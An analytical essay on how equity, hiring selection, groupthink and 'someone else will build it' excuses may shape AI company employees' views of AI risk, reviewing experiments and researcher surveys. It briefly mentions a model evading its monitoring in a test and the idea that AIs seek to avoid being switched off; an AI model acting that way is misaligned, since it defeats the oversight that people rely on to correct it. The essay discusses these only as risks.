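For *Seeing Green*, Hanlon, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 3,806 American adults around the 2024 presidential election. About 950 people received $50 or $100 of shares in renewable energy companies, mostly solar, and a similar number received the same amounts in fossil-fuel companies such as ExxonMobil. Another 499 people traded with pretend money and had a small chance of winning the real value, and 1,400 received no portfolio. The traders could buy and sell each week for six weeks and then collected whatever their holdings were worth.

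Separate anonymous surveys asked participants whether humans cause climate change and what governments and companies should do about it. Participants could also promise part of a possible $50 prize to an environmental charity. Hanlon and colleagues combined the answers into one measure of support for climate action. Very few participants seem to have connected the surveys with the trading. When the traders said what they thought researchers could learn from the trading, only 13 mentioned the environment or the climate.

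Owners of oil shares became more supportive of climate action, whereas they should have become less supportive if a financial stake makes people believe what suits them. The table shows how far each group differed from people with no portfolio, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average.

| Starting portfolio | After three weeks | At the end of trading |
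|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | +0.059 | +0.089 |
| Fossil fuels | +0.033 | +0.057 |
| Pretend money | −0.001 | +0.035 |

The fossil-fuel result after three weeks and both pretend-money results were too small to distinguish from zero. The later fossil-fuel result was a modest gain of 0.057 SD, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Eight months after trading ended, the effect of having had any portfolio had fallen to 0.038 SD, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

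Hanlon and colleagues think the participants learned something. People with real money in energy companies read more financial news and got less of their news from social media. They also became better at estimating how much carbon the companies emitted. The effects were larger among people who had started out less supportive of climate action, perhaps because they had more to learn.

Hanlon and colleagues conclude that motivated beliefs are unlikely to explain the results. That seems right about the main effect, but there could still be a smaller bias underneath it. Suppose that owning any energy shares raises support for climate action by *L* through learning, and that self-interest adds *M* for people with solar shares and subtracts *M* for people with oil shares. Then:

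*L* + *M* = 0.089

*L* − *M* = 0.057

This gives *L* = 0.073 and *M* = 0.016, so self-interest would have about a fifth of the effect of learning. By the end of trading, participants had been free for some weeks to swap oil shares for solar ones, which makes the comparison less clear. The results after three weeks, before any swapping, give a similar *M* of 0.013. Neither estimate of *M* is reliable, because if the type of share made no difference, chance would still put the solar group this far ahead about 7% of the time at the end and 14% of the time after three weeks.

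This matters for AI companies because their employees would probably learn less from owning shares. Someone who had never thought about ExxonMobil might learn a lot about it by owning a little of its stock, but an engineer who builds AI models already knows a lot about AI. With less learning to offset it, any effect of self-interest would be easier to see. An effect of 0.016 SD would be far too small to explain why a whole industry resists an idea, although the stakes in this experiment were also tiny.

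An earlier experiment had a similar result but is harder to interpret. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, gave Israeli voters either Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Participants' votes shifted towards parties more supportive of the peace process. The two kinds of assets eventually had similar effects, although people with Palestinian assets were more likely to connect their value with peace. But peace could plausibly raise the value of both, so self-interest and learning would have pushed people in the same direction. The oil shares are more informative because self-interest should have pushed their owners the other way.

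Owning shares may also affect people's wider political views. In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo gave people in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Of the 2,700 adults who took part, 60% had never invested in the stock market before. In an earlier draft (2017), they reported that the investors moved to the right on fairness, redistribution and whether success comes from luck or merit, and became more supportive of privatising national insurance and letting people invest their own savings in the stock market.

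Self-interest explains this poorly, since a small investor gains nothing by deciding that successful people deserve their success. The investors also did not adopt right-wing positions on everything. Hanlon and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that owning financial assets made British voters more likely to vote to remain in the European Union. Perhaps investing led participants to see the economy more as investors do. If being paid in shares has the same effect on AI employees, it might make them warier of regulation in general. They might then be less receptive to warnings about AI, which often come with calls for regulation, though nobody seems to have tested this.

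Bernard, Cade and Hodge (2018), in *Investor Behavior and the Benefits of Direct Stock Ownership*, gave graduate business students $20 of shares, either in Starbucks or in one of three companies that do not compete with it. About three months later, the students said how likely they would be to vote for a $15 minimum wage in their state, a regulation that would have been costly for Starbucks. They also submitted records of their spending at Starbucks.

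The 269 students who provided data showed little sign of bias. On average, those who owned Starbucks stock were not clearly more opposed to the minimum wage, did not clearly spend more on the company's coffee and were no more optimistic about its future earnings. A journal had accepted the researchers' plan before they had any results, so they could not quietly drop the experiment if they disliked the outcome. This makes the finding more credible.

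Bernard and colleagues found stronger effects on regulatory views among older students and US nationals, who are more likely to vote on American political questions. They had planned these comparisons in advance, but a study that compares many subgroups will usually find some differences by chance, so this result needs repeating. They also found that Starbucks shareholders felt more uncomfortable about voting for measures that would hurt the company. Twenty dollars apparently made people feel a conflict of interest without changing the average person's vote. Bernard and colleagues point out that people can relieve such discomfort by changing either what they do or what they think. Someone with millions of dollars in one company might feel much more of it.

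### How owners react to bad news

*Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2019) used an artificial market to test how people respond to good and bad news about things they own. Participants spent an allowance on three of six goods that looked identical at the start. In each of 15 rounds, each good's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, which participants had to estimate from its past price changes. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates and kept the final value of their goods.

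Participants overreacted to good and bad news about the goods they owned. When a good had gained more than 20%, owners estimated its chance of rising at about five percentage points higher than non-owners who had seen the same record. When a good had lost value, owners' estimates were about two points lower than non-owners'. Estimates for goods that people did not own were close to those calculated using probability theory.

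Hartzmark and colleagues argue that this rules out motivated belief as the explanation, because owners who believed what they wanted to believe would have been more optimistic whatever happened. They think ownership makes people pay more attention to recent news and read too much into it. To check, they asked some participants to estimate the chances only for goods they did not own. These participants overreacted in the same way, even though they had nothing to gain.

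Owners responded more strongly to gains than to losses, which may still reflect some wishful thinking. But the gains were also larger than the losses, so the comparison is not quite fair. Hartzmark and colleagues excluded 188 of the 598 people who completed the study because those participants did not seem to understand it. Including them gave the same pattern, but with more noise.

A second experiment used real products. People who had received a portable phone charger wanted an average of $34.47 to part with it, while people without one would pay $28.93. This gap roughly doubled after everyone saw good customer ratings and disappeared after they saw bad ones.

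A survey of American consumers suggests that something similar happens with real investments. Hartzmark and colleagues found that people who owned shares relied about twice as much as non-owners on recent stock market returns when predicting future ones. The researchers had not assigned the shares at random, though, so the owners may have differed in other ways.

Wishful thinking and overreaction to news are hard to tell apart while a company is doing well, because both make its owners too optimistic. Employees of a successful AI company have mostly seen good news about their shares. After a large fall in the share price, employees who overreact to news should become more pessimistic than outsiders, while wishful thinkers should stay hopeful.

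Even that test would be about the company's prospects rather than the danger of its products. Evidence that a new model can do dangerous things may also show that it is very capable, which could raise the share price. A shareholder who follows such news closely might become both more worried about AI and more confident about the shares.

### From $100 to $10 million

The largest portfolio in *Seeing Green* was $100, which was about 5% of the median participant's liquid assets (cash and anything they could quickly turn into cash) and about 20% for participants in the poorest third. An employee of an AI company may have most of their wealth in that company. Press estimates suggest that the typical Anthropic employee has something like $10 million in equity, which would be 100,000 times as much as that portfolio.

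Nobody knows how the effect grows with the size of the stake. Hanlon and colleagues found similar results for $50 and $100 portfolios, but most people could lose either amount without much regret. Hanlon and colleagues also mention an American experiment that paid people $1,000 a month and found no effect on their political attitudes. Those payments were much larger, but they were income rather than a stake in a company, and recipients got the same amount whatever they believed and whatever happened to any industry.

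How long someone owns shares could matter too. The effects in *Seeing Green* grew between the third week and the end of trading, then faded in the months after participants gave up their shares. An employee whose equity vests over four years has much longer to get used to thinking like an owner. The extra time would strengthen any bias, but it would also give the employee more opportunity to learn about the dangers of AI.

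Shares are also only part of what ties people to an AI company. An employee's career may depend on the field's reputation, and some coworkers may be close friends. These ties remain even if the employee sells their shares. The experiments were designed to isolate the effect of owning shares, so they excluded these other ties and cannot show how much they matter. The studies of Google and the mortgage managers included them but could not separate their effects from the effect of money.

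The participants in *Seeing Green* were also members of the public judging a subject they did not work on. AI employees know more about AI. A financial stake could affect their judgment less, because they have good information and can recognise a weak excuse, or more, because they know more respectable arguments against any conclusion they dislike.

There is very little research on how technology workers judge evidence of harm. In a master's thesis at San Jose State University, *Motivated Reasoning in Technology Workers*, Feath (2023) asked 221 of them to evaluate conflicting evidence on whether social media causes harm. General measures of analytic and reflective thinking did not predict biased reasoning. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against their own views, did show less bias. The open-mindedness result came from an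 analysis that Feath added afterwards, so it is tentative and needs follow-up.

The thesis measured bias towards what people already believed. It did not test whether workers with more shares, or workers at social media companies, were more dismissive of the evidence. Even if it had, it could have reliably detected only a fairly large difference. If half of the 221 workers had owned shares in a social media company, the study would have had an 80% chance, by the usual statistical standards, of detecting a gap of about 0.38 SD between owners and non-owners. The same chance of detecting 0.089 SD, the larger effect in *Seeing Green*, would require about 4,000 people, and 0.057 SD would require nearly 10,000.

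Researchers need fewer people if they survey the same ones before and after, as Hanlon and colleagues did. Stakes of millions of dollars might also have effects large enough for a small study to detect. But a small survey of AI employees that found no link between shares and beliefs would be very weak evidence that no link exists.

A company could run a better study by copying Google's betting market. Employees would bet on short-term safety questions, such as whether outsiders will break the next model's safeguards within a week of release. The company would hide bettors' identities from managers, so that nobody gained by making a project look good, and let independent researchers match each employee's bets to their equity and vesting dates. If owning shares distorts judgment, employees with more at stake should be more overoptimistic about these questions than colleagues who do the same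 work and sit nearby.

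## How a belief comes to be shared across a company

Suppose such a betting market showed that nearly everyone at an AI company thinks the danger is small. Most of them may have held that view before they applied, so the result would not establish that working there had changed their minds.

### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose a company offers jobs to 1,000 qualified engineers, of whom 300 think the risk from AI is high. Of the 700 who are not worried, 30% (210 people) accept. The worried engineers are a third as likely to accept, so 10% of them (30 people) join. Only 12.5% of the company's 240 engineers are then worried, compared with 30% of those it approached, even though nobody has changed their mind.

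Departures can widen the gap. Suppose that each year 20% of the worried engineers and 10% of the others leave, while the company hires from the same pool and stays the same size. Worried engineers stay for five years on average and the others for ten, so the worried share eventually falls to about 6.7%. If the company instead doubles in size every year, the share falls only to about 11.6%, because most of the staff have had little time to leave.

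Something like this seems to happen at OpenAI. Leo Gao, who works there, wrote in a comment on the forum essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* that many people who fear extinction from AI refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He guessed that the vast majority of his colleagues do not take extinction seriously. This is one insider's impression, and Gao is himself worried about the risk. He also said that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and if so, hiring probably matters more than departures.

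Some departures matter more than their number suggests, though. David Robinson left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, and wrote in an essay that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches. Losing him hardly changes the average opinion at OpenAI, but it removes a worried person whose work colleagues had reason to read. (Not everyone leaves by choice. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests before safety.)

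Selection can also make a company's workforce wrong when the profession is right on average. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 10%, and half of all engineers guess 5% while the other half guess 15%, so the average guess is correct. If only those who guess 5% are willing to work at a certain company, its entire staff will sincerely believe the chance is 5%.

The reverse happens at a company that recruits people who are worried about AI. If the 300 worried engineers were three times as likely to accept as the others, rather than a third as likely, they would make up 56% of the staff. Anthropic may be an example. In June 2026 it became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That call presumably appeals more to worried engineers than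 to others. Employees at either kind of company might put too much weight on their colleagues' agreement, which is only weak evidence that they are right because people who disagreed were less likely to work there.

A researcher could measure how much of a common opinion comes from selection by surveying everyone who receives a job offer, including those who decline, and surveying the recruits again two years later. Any gap at the time of the offer between those who accept and those who decline comes from selection. A later change in the recruits' views could come from money, colleagues or learning more.

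People may also avoid a company out of conscience, even if they could do some good there. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) describes laboratory labour markets in which some jobs required people to make a dishonest statement and reduce a donation to a good cause. In one experiment the number of jobs was fixed, so turning one down did not prevent any harm, but whoever took it could give up some money to reduce the harm. Someone who cared only about results should have wanted this job as much as a similar one that did good. Participants with stronger moral objections still tended to stay away, leaving more of the jobs to those who minded least.

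This does not necessarily produce a callous workforce. Schneider and colleagues found that people in the harmful jobs reduced the harm more often than people in the beneficial jobs increased the benefit, though they were not certain why. They also found that work people regard as immoral pays more, both in the laboratory and in Swiss labour market data. High pay at AI companies might therefore result partly from worried people staying away, though a shortage of skilled engineers would also raise pay.

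### Bénabou's model of groupthink

Selection explains why colleagues agree when they meet, but not why a whole company would go on to ignore the same warning. The psychologist Irving Janis studied failures of that kind, such as the US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and in 1972 named the cause "groupthink". In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou worked out how it could arise among people who each do what is best for themselves.

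In his model, several people work on a joint project. Each decides whether to press on (*e* = 1) or stop (*e* = 0), and pressing on has a personal cost *c*. Each person later receives:

*U* = *θ*[*αe* + (1 − *α*)*E*]

Here *E* is the average choice of the others, and *θ* is the project's eventual value, which may be negative. *α* measures how much a person's outcome depends on their own choice. If *α* is small, the outcome depends mostly on colleagues' choices.

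Before choosing, everyone sees the same signal, which is either good or bad news about the project. People can accept bad news or ignore it, which in the model means remembering it as good news. As in Brunnermeier and Parker's model, false hope is pleasant but leads people to make worse decisions, in this case continuing with the project when they should stop.

Some invented numbers show how colleagues affect this choice. Let *θ* be 10 after good news and −10 after bad news, and let the chance of good news be 80%. Let *α* be 0.2 and *c* be 1. People enjoy or dread a future payoff a quarter as much as they will feel it when it arrives. For simplicity, ignoring the news takes no effort and people care equally about the present and the future. An engineer who has just seen bad news then faces these totals:

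| What her colleagues do | She accepts the news | She ignores the news |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ignore it and press on | −10 | −9.5 |

If her colleagues stop, the project ends, so she loses nothing by accepting the news. If she ignores it, she gains 2.5 units from false hope but loses 1 by working and 2 later, so she does better to accept it.

If her colleagues press on, she will lose 8 because of them whatever she does. If she accepts the news, she also loses 2 from dreading that loss, for a total of −10. If she ignores it, she loses 1 in effort and 10 in the end but gains 1.5 from hope, for a total of −9.5. Her hope is weaker than before because she knows that people here, herself included, tend to forget bad news, so she trusts her memory of good news only as much as the original 80% chance. Ignoring the news is now slightly better for her. Her colleagues reason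 in the same way, so they all end up with −9.5 when they could have had 0.

When bad news means that pressing on does harm (*θ* is negative), one person's denial makes denial more attractive to others. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses when effort is still worthwhile despite the bad news (*θ* stays positive), as on a sports team that is losing but should still try hard. The others' optimism then makes the bad news less bad, so each person finds it easier to accept.

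For the same group to be able to settle into either realism or denial, the harm from colleagues has to be large enough. Writing *q* for the chance of good news, and *θ*H and *θ*L for the project's value after good and bad news, the condition is:

(1 − *q*)(*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*L)

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 8. The condition also requires people to feel future payoffs in advance between about 21% and 30% as strongly as when they arrive. Below that range, everyone would face the news, and above it, everyone would ignore it.

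This differs from ordinary copying, in which people assume that others know something they don't. Google employees who bet like their office neighbours, for example, may have been learning from them. In Bénabou's model everyone has seen the same evidence, so sharing more information would not help.

Denial spreads more easily when people have few ways to leave a company or sell their shares in it, because their fate then depends more on their colleagues. Bénabou gives the example of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in Enron shares, and most never sold, though they could have at almost any time. Employees with unvested equity, by contrast, cannot sell it.

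### Applying the model to an AI company

At a company racing to build AI, the bad news might be a test in which a new model evades its monitoring. An engineer who expects the company to stop and fix the problem can more easily take the result seriously. If she expects it to launch the model anyway, taking the result seriously means living with a danger she cannot prevent, and it may be easier to decide that the test was badly designed. Competition makes this worse because she also has to think about what rival companies will do.

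But some of the model's assumptions may not hold at AI companies. In the model, people who accept bad news stop working, because their only reward is the project's outcome. An AI engineer earns a salary whatever the outcome, so she can believe the danger is serious and keep working. A company can therefore continue without anyone being in denial. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise bad news, but AI researchers disagree about what most safety tests mean.

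Another problem is that extinction would kill outsiders as well as employees, so the general public has as much reason as an AI engineer to avoid thinking about it. Employees do have more to look forward to if all goes well, and in the model that strengthens denial. But the model more naturally explains why employees overlook the risk of their company going bankrupt than why they and the public would view the risk of extinction differently.

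Bénabou also predicts that attitudes spread mainly from the top down. A manager's mistake can cost workers their jobs, while one worker's mistake does little to the manager, so workers have more reason to adopt the manager's way of handling bad news. This prediction fits the AI industry poorly. If Anyone Builds It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Several other leaders have said similar things, yet by Gao's account most OpenAI employees do not take extinction seriously. Perhaps employees pay more attention to their leaders' actions than to their statements. Gao's simpler explanation is that leaders find it very hard to make employees believe anything in particular. He doubted, for example, that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions on the future of delivery drones.

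Bénabou acknowledged that no one had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, and relied instead on case studies and official investigations. He argued that social pressure alone could not explain the disasters, citing mortgage managers who bought homes near the peak of the housing bubble. But their purchases do not show that their errors spread in the way the model describes.

If he is right, a company has a reason to protect dissent in advance. Once everyone is committed to denial, a colleague who brings up the bad news only spoils their hopes, and they may all prefer not to listen, even though they would have been better off agreeing beforehand to hear such people out.

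### Pride, status and the word "doomer"

Gao thought that many senior staff at OpenAI no longer work for money. Some want to achieve something great in machine learning, and others like writing code or being part of something important. He guessed that very able people who care mainly about money leave after a few years to retire or start their own company. So money may have the least influence on the opinions of employees who stay after becoming rich.

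Pride in their work could bias them instead. To admit the danger, a person who has spent ten years on a technology would have to accept that those years may have done harm. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts how Thomas Midgley, a chemist who insisted that the lead he worked with was safe, gave himself lead poisoning. He evidently believed this enough to risk his own health. But he also had a career to protect, so we can't separate the effect of pride from that of money in his case.

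Labels can discourage people from expressing even moderate opinions. "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. An engineer who thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster does not expect one, but colleagues may still call her a doomer and dismiss her as that type of person without discussing her estimate. Staff at a company full of worried people could do the same to a sceptic by calling him reckless. If enough people keep quiet to avoid a label, their colleagues may mistake the silence for agreement.

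Politics also plays a part. Gao said that much of the hostility to AI safety comes from a wider dislike of a society that people find too cautious, and that he and many other safety researchers had some sympathy with that dislike. Someone who is tired of pointless safety rules may reject warnings about AI before considering how those warnings differ.

Some people in the industry accept that the risk is large and have got used to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that bridge engineers generally aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange estimates above 10% for the chance of catastrophe. They suspect that these numbers do not feel real to many of the people who give them. They also suggest that talking about the risk could raise or lower a person's status. In 2015, a founder could sound visionary by saying that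 AI might end the world, as long as he did not seem too upset about it, but people who treated the prospect as unacceptable got puzzled looks. These are guesses about other people's minds by two committed campaigners, although they knew many of the people involved.

Ordinary indifference may explain more than any of this. When another commenter asked Gao whether OpenAI had a taboo against discussing the risk, he replied that none was necessary. He said most people care about their families, their pay and whether their colleagues are pleasant, and see no need to settle deep disagreements at work. Recruits from Google and Amazon, he added, tend to cluster together and keep their old habits. If that is typical, a fast-growing AI company may not have a common belief about AI risk.

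### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

People who are worried about AI often say they work on it because it will be built with or without them. Elon Musk, who had called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that it was coming whatever he did, and "you can either be a spectator or a participant." Gao reported that people at OpenAI also use this argument.

Experiments suggest that "someone else will do it anyway" can be a powerful excuse. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, had people trade in markets where each trade earned them money but cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only once, so anyone who refused could reduce the total harm. Only 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively large harm. When each person could trade up to three times,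 but refusing could still reduce the harm, 32% did. In another market, any trader could meet all the demand, so refusing just left the trade to someone else, and 83% tried to make such trades.

The participants rated trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was fine. Ziegler and colleagues also led some participants to expect more trading from others, and these participants traded more themselves. An engineer who relies on the same argument may likewise think the work is wrong and do it anyway.

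Other studies disagree about how much the excuse that someone else would do it anyway matters when people know an act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found results consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect. Their 2017 working paper of the same title concluded more firmly that people did not use the excuse when a norm condemned the selfish act, but were more inclined to act selfishly when there was no norm and somebody else could do it. The AI industry has no settled norm against building powerful models, so the excuse may have more influence there.

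Even a brief reminder of an excuse may lead people to act more selfishly. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked 2,414 Germans to choose between products such as a cheap flight and a more expensive train journey with lower emissions. Some read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In preliminary results, they made more selfish choices and seemed less morally troubled by them. Telling people that their seat might otherwise stay empty had an even stronger effect. Staff at an AI company that has already paid for its computer chips could be tempted by the similar thought that the chips would otherwise sit idle.

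The participants in these experiments knew what the harm was, so none of the experiments tested whether the excuse makes people underestimate it. The results show why worried people might take part, but not why other people aren't worried.

The argument is sometimes sound, depending on whether the risk would be just as high if the person refused. That is nearly true for one engineer at a company of thousands. The company would hire somebody else, probably a little less able, and lose some time. If the engineer would push for better safety tests and the replacement would not, taking the job might even reduce the risk.

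For a whole company the argument is much less certain. Suppose five companies are racing and the most careful one withdraws. The others might then be under less pressure to hurry, which would lower the risk of catastrophe. But a less careful company would be more likely to win, which would raise the risk. Staying reduces the risk only if the second effect is larger. Nobody knows the size of either effect, and staff at all five companies may believe that theirs is the careful one. One reply to the forum essay called this reasoning sensible if the company really will use its power well, but called it worrying that so many people at so many companies rely on it.

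The argument fails if all the companies stop together, since nobody would be left to replace them. Engineers can point to their employer, employers to their rivals, and American companies to China. Each may be right that acting alone would achieve little, but that is a reason to seek an agreement that binds everyone. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. As Axios explains, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by racing whatever the others do, although all of them might be safer if they slowed down together.

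The argument that "someone else will build it" is about what one person can change. It applies equally to a harmless technology and a deadly one, so it is no reason to think the danger is small. An engineer who relies on it should still want to know how large the danger is, because that determines how much effort an agreement to stop would be worth. A lack of interest in the size of the danger suggests that the argument has become an excuse for not looking at the risk. One could also ask the engineer whether he or she would stop if every other company verifiably stopped too. Someone who says no must have another reason for continuing, perhaps a belief that the risk is low or that the benefits are worth it, and should be able to defend that reason with evidence.

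## What surveys and open letters show about AI workers' views

If working at an AI company makes people less worried about AI risk, whether through money, colleagues or pride, then company researchers should worry less than university researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared the two groups in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024, and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government.

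### Company researchers and university researchers

Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as the financial argument predicts. The sectors hardly differed on many other questions. Similar shares of each thought that most people do not understand the potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

The sectors also agreed on a question that touched the companies' money directly. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of other people's text and images, so having to get every creator's permission would be very expensive. Among academic researchers, 47% thought companies should need explicit permission. Among industry researchers, 43% did, and the gap was not statistically significant. If employers' interests generally shaped researchers' opinions, they should have shaped this one. (Many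 of the industry researchers may have worked for firms that don't train large models, though, in which case they had less to lose.)

The statement that the public worries too much is also vague, because it does not specify a risk. Company researchers named hype as their main worry about AI more often than university researchers did (7% against 4%), and someone who thinks AI is oversold may well think people are too frightened of it. Owning shares should instead encourage the belief that AI is as powerful as its promoters claim, since AI companies are worth more if that is true. Company researchers also named job losses a little more often (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. The difference on environmental damage fits the financial argument better, but it concerns very few people.

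The hype and jobs figures come from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues treat this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate. But a person who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone could still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The figure also depends on how one sorts the answers. Alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment were separate categories that together made up another 8.6%, though some answers counted in more than one category.

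A differently worded question gives a very different impression. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and leave no room for other ways of seeing the risk. Both results could be true of the same people, who may give catastrophe a sizeable probability when asked for a number but seldom think about it otherwise.

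O'Donovan and colleagues report no tendency for company researchers to name existential risk less often than university researchers, but they could easily have missed one. If all the respondents outside universities had worked in companies, there would have been about 850 company answers to the open question. The survey would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about two percentage points, such as 2% in companies against 4% in universities. It would probably have missed a much smaller gap, though such a gap could still mean that university researchers were 50% more likely to name the risk.

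Respondents' worries were more closely related to their forecasts than to where they worked. About half thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. Yet the people who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Wanting fast development is therefore weak evidence that someone has overlooked the danger.

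The survey is a limited guide to views inside AI companies. Only about 5% of the people who received the email finished the questionnaire, and they may have been unusually interested in such questions. The sample came from published papers, so it missed engineers who build models but don't publish. "Industry" could mean a frontier AI company or a hospital supplier that uses AI to read scans. The answers date from mid-2024, when models were far less capable.

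### Fourteen people from industry

Field surveyed far fewer people but asked more directly about catastrophe. He emailed about 1,090 machine-learning researchers and engineers, most of whom had papers at a leading academic conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for six of the statements.

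| Statement | Academics | Industry | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |
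| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that people overstate the catastrophic risks. To judge whether the gap means anything, one can compare it with its standard error, which measures how much such a gap would vary by chance from one sample to another. Field's averages fit 14 industry respondents and 55 academics (3.57, for instance, is 50 divided by 14). The answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the standard error is:

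1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55) ≈ 0.36

The gap is only 0.30, and chance would produce one at least that large about 40% of the time if the two groups held identical views. Field's published shares suggest a slightly larger industry group of 18 people (16% of 111). That would lower the standard error to about 0.31, which is still larger than the gap.

But industry staff were less inclined than academics to think that advanced AI is too far away to worry about, that people can always turn it off, or that safety work wastes time. None of the gaps in the table exceeds about 1.3 standard errors, so the survey can't establish whether industry staff are more or less worried than academics. The true gap on the first statement could plausibly be a full point, which would be large on a five-point scale.

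The academics' answers are more informative because more of them responded. On average, they leaned slightly towards thinking that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Some may have consulted for AI companies or hoped to join one, but few can have had millions of dollars in unvested shares. People can evidently be sceptical of these risks without having a large financial stake.

### People who have not met the arguments

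Field's own explanation is that many experts don't know the case for concern. He asked how familiar they were with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. This is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. Of the respondents, 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is a mistake.)

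Respondents who knew less about AI safety concepts were also less worried. Among those who knew the concept of "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The term means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Similarly, 29% of those who knew about instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others.

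Unfamiliarity with the argument for AI risk could produce the same dismissive answer as a financial stake. An engineer can spend years making models faster without needing to ask what a much more capable model might do, and may reject a film plot about evil robots and think that settles the subject. Unlike share ownership, this explanation also applies to the sceptical academics. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a good explanation of the argument might help, whereas selling the engineer's shares would make no difference.

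But the evidence for it is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risk was −0.23, so the two share only about 5% of their variation. The handful of safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried, could have produced much of that correlation alone. The causal direction is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. People can also know the idea without knowing the term. About half the respondents thought that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means.

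Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI, including a passage by Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. If people were sceptical mainly because they had not encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made them more worried than the magazine article did. Respondents' answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the different readings had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of scepticism, because the readings took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

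Money could also keep workers unfamiliar with the arguments about AI risk. People can avoid reading about a subject they expect to dislike, and an engineer with valuable shares may have more reason to avoid this one. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the best arguments to employees who have never encountered them. If unfamiliarity is the whole problem, employees with a lot of equity should change their minds about as much as those with little. If equity is distorting their judgment, those with a lot should find more faults in the arguments, as heavy coffee drinkers did with the article on caffeine.

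Even people who know the arguments well disagree about them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to split what guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast said about AI into separate premises, and had two people check a sample. The guests drew 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts.

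Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both know the subject well, but LeCun puts the risk close to zero and Yampolskiy puts it close to certainty. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up, with each person's own AI assistant filtering out manipulation much as a spam filter does. Yampolskiy thinks that keeping an ever-improving AI under control permanently would require complex software that never has a bug.

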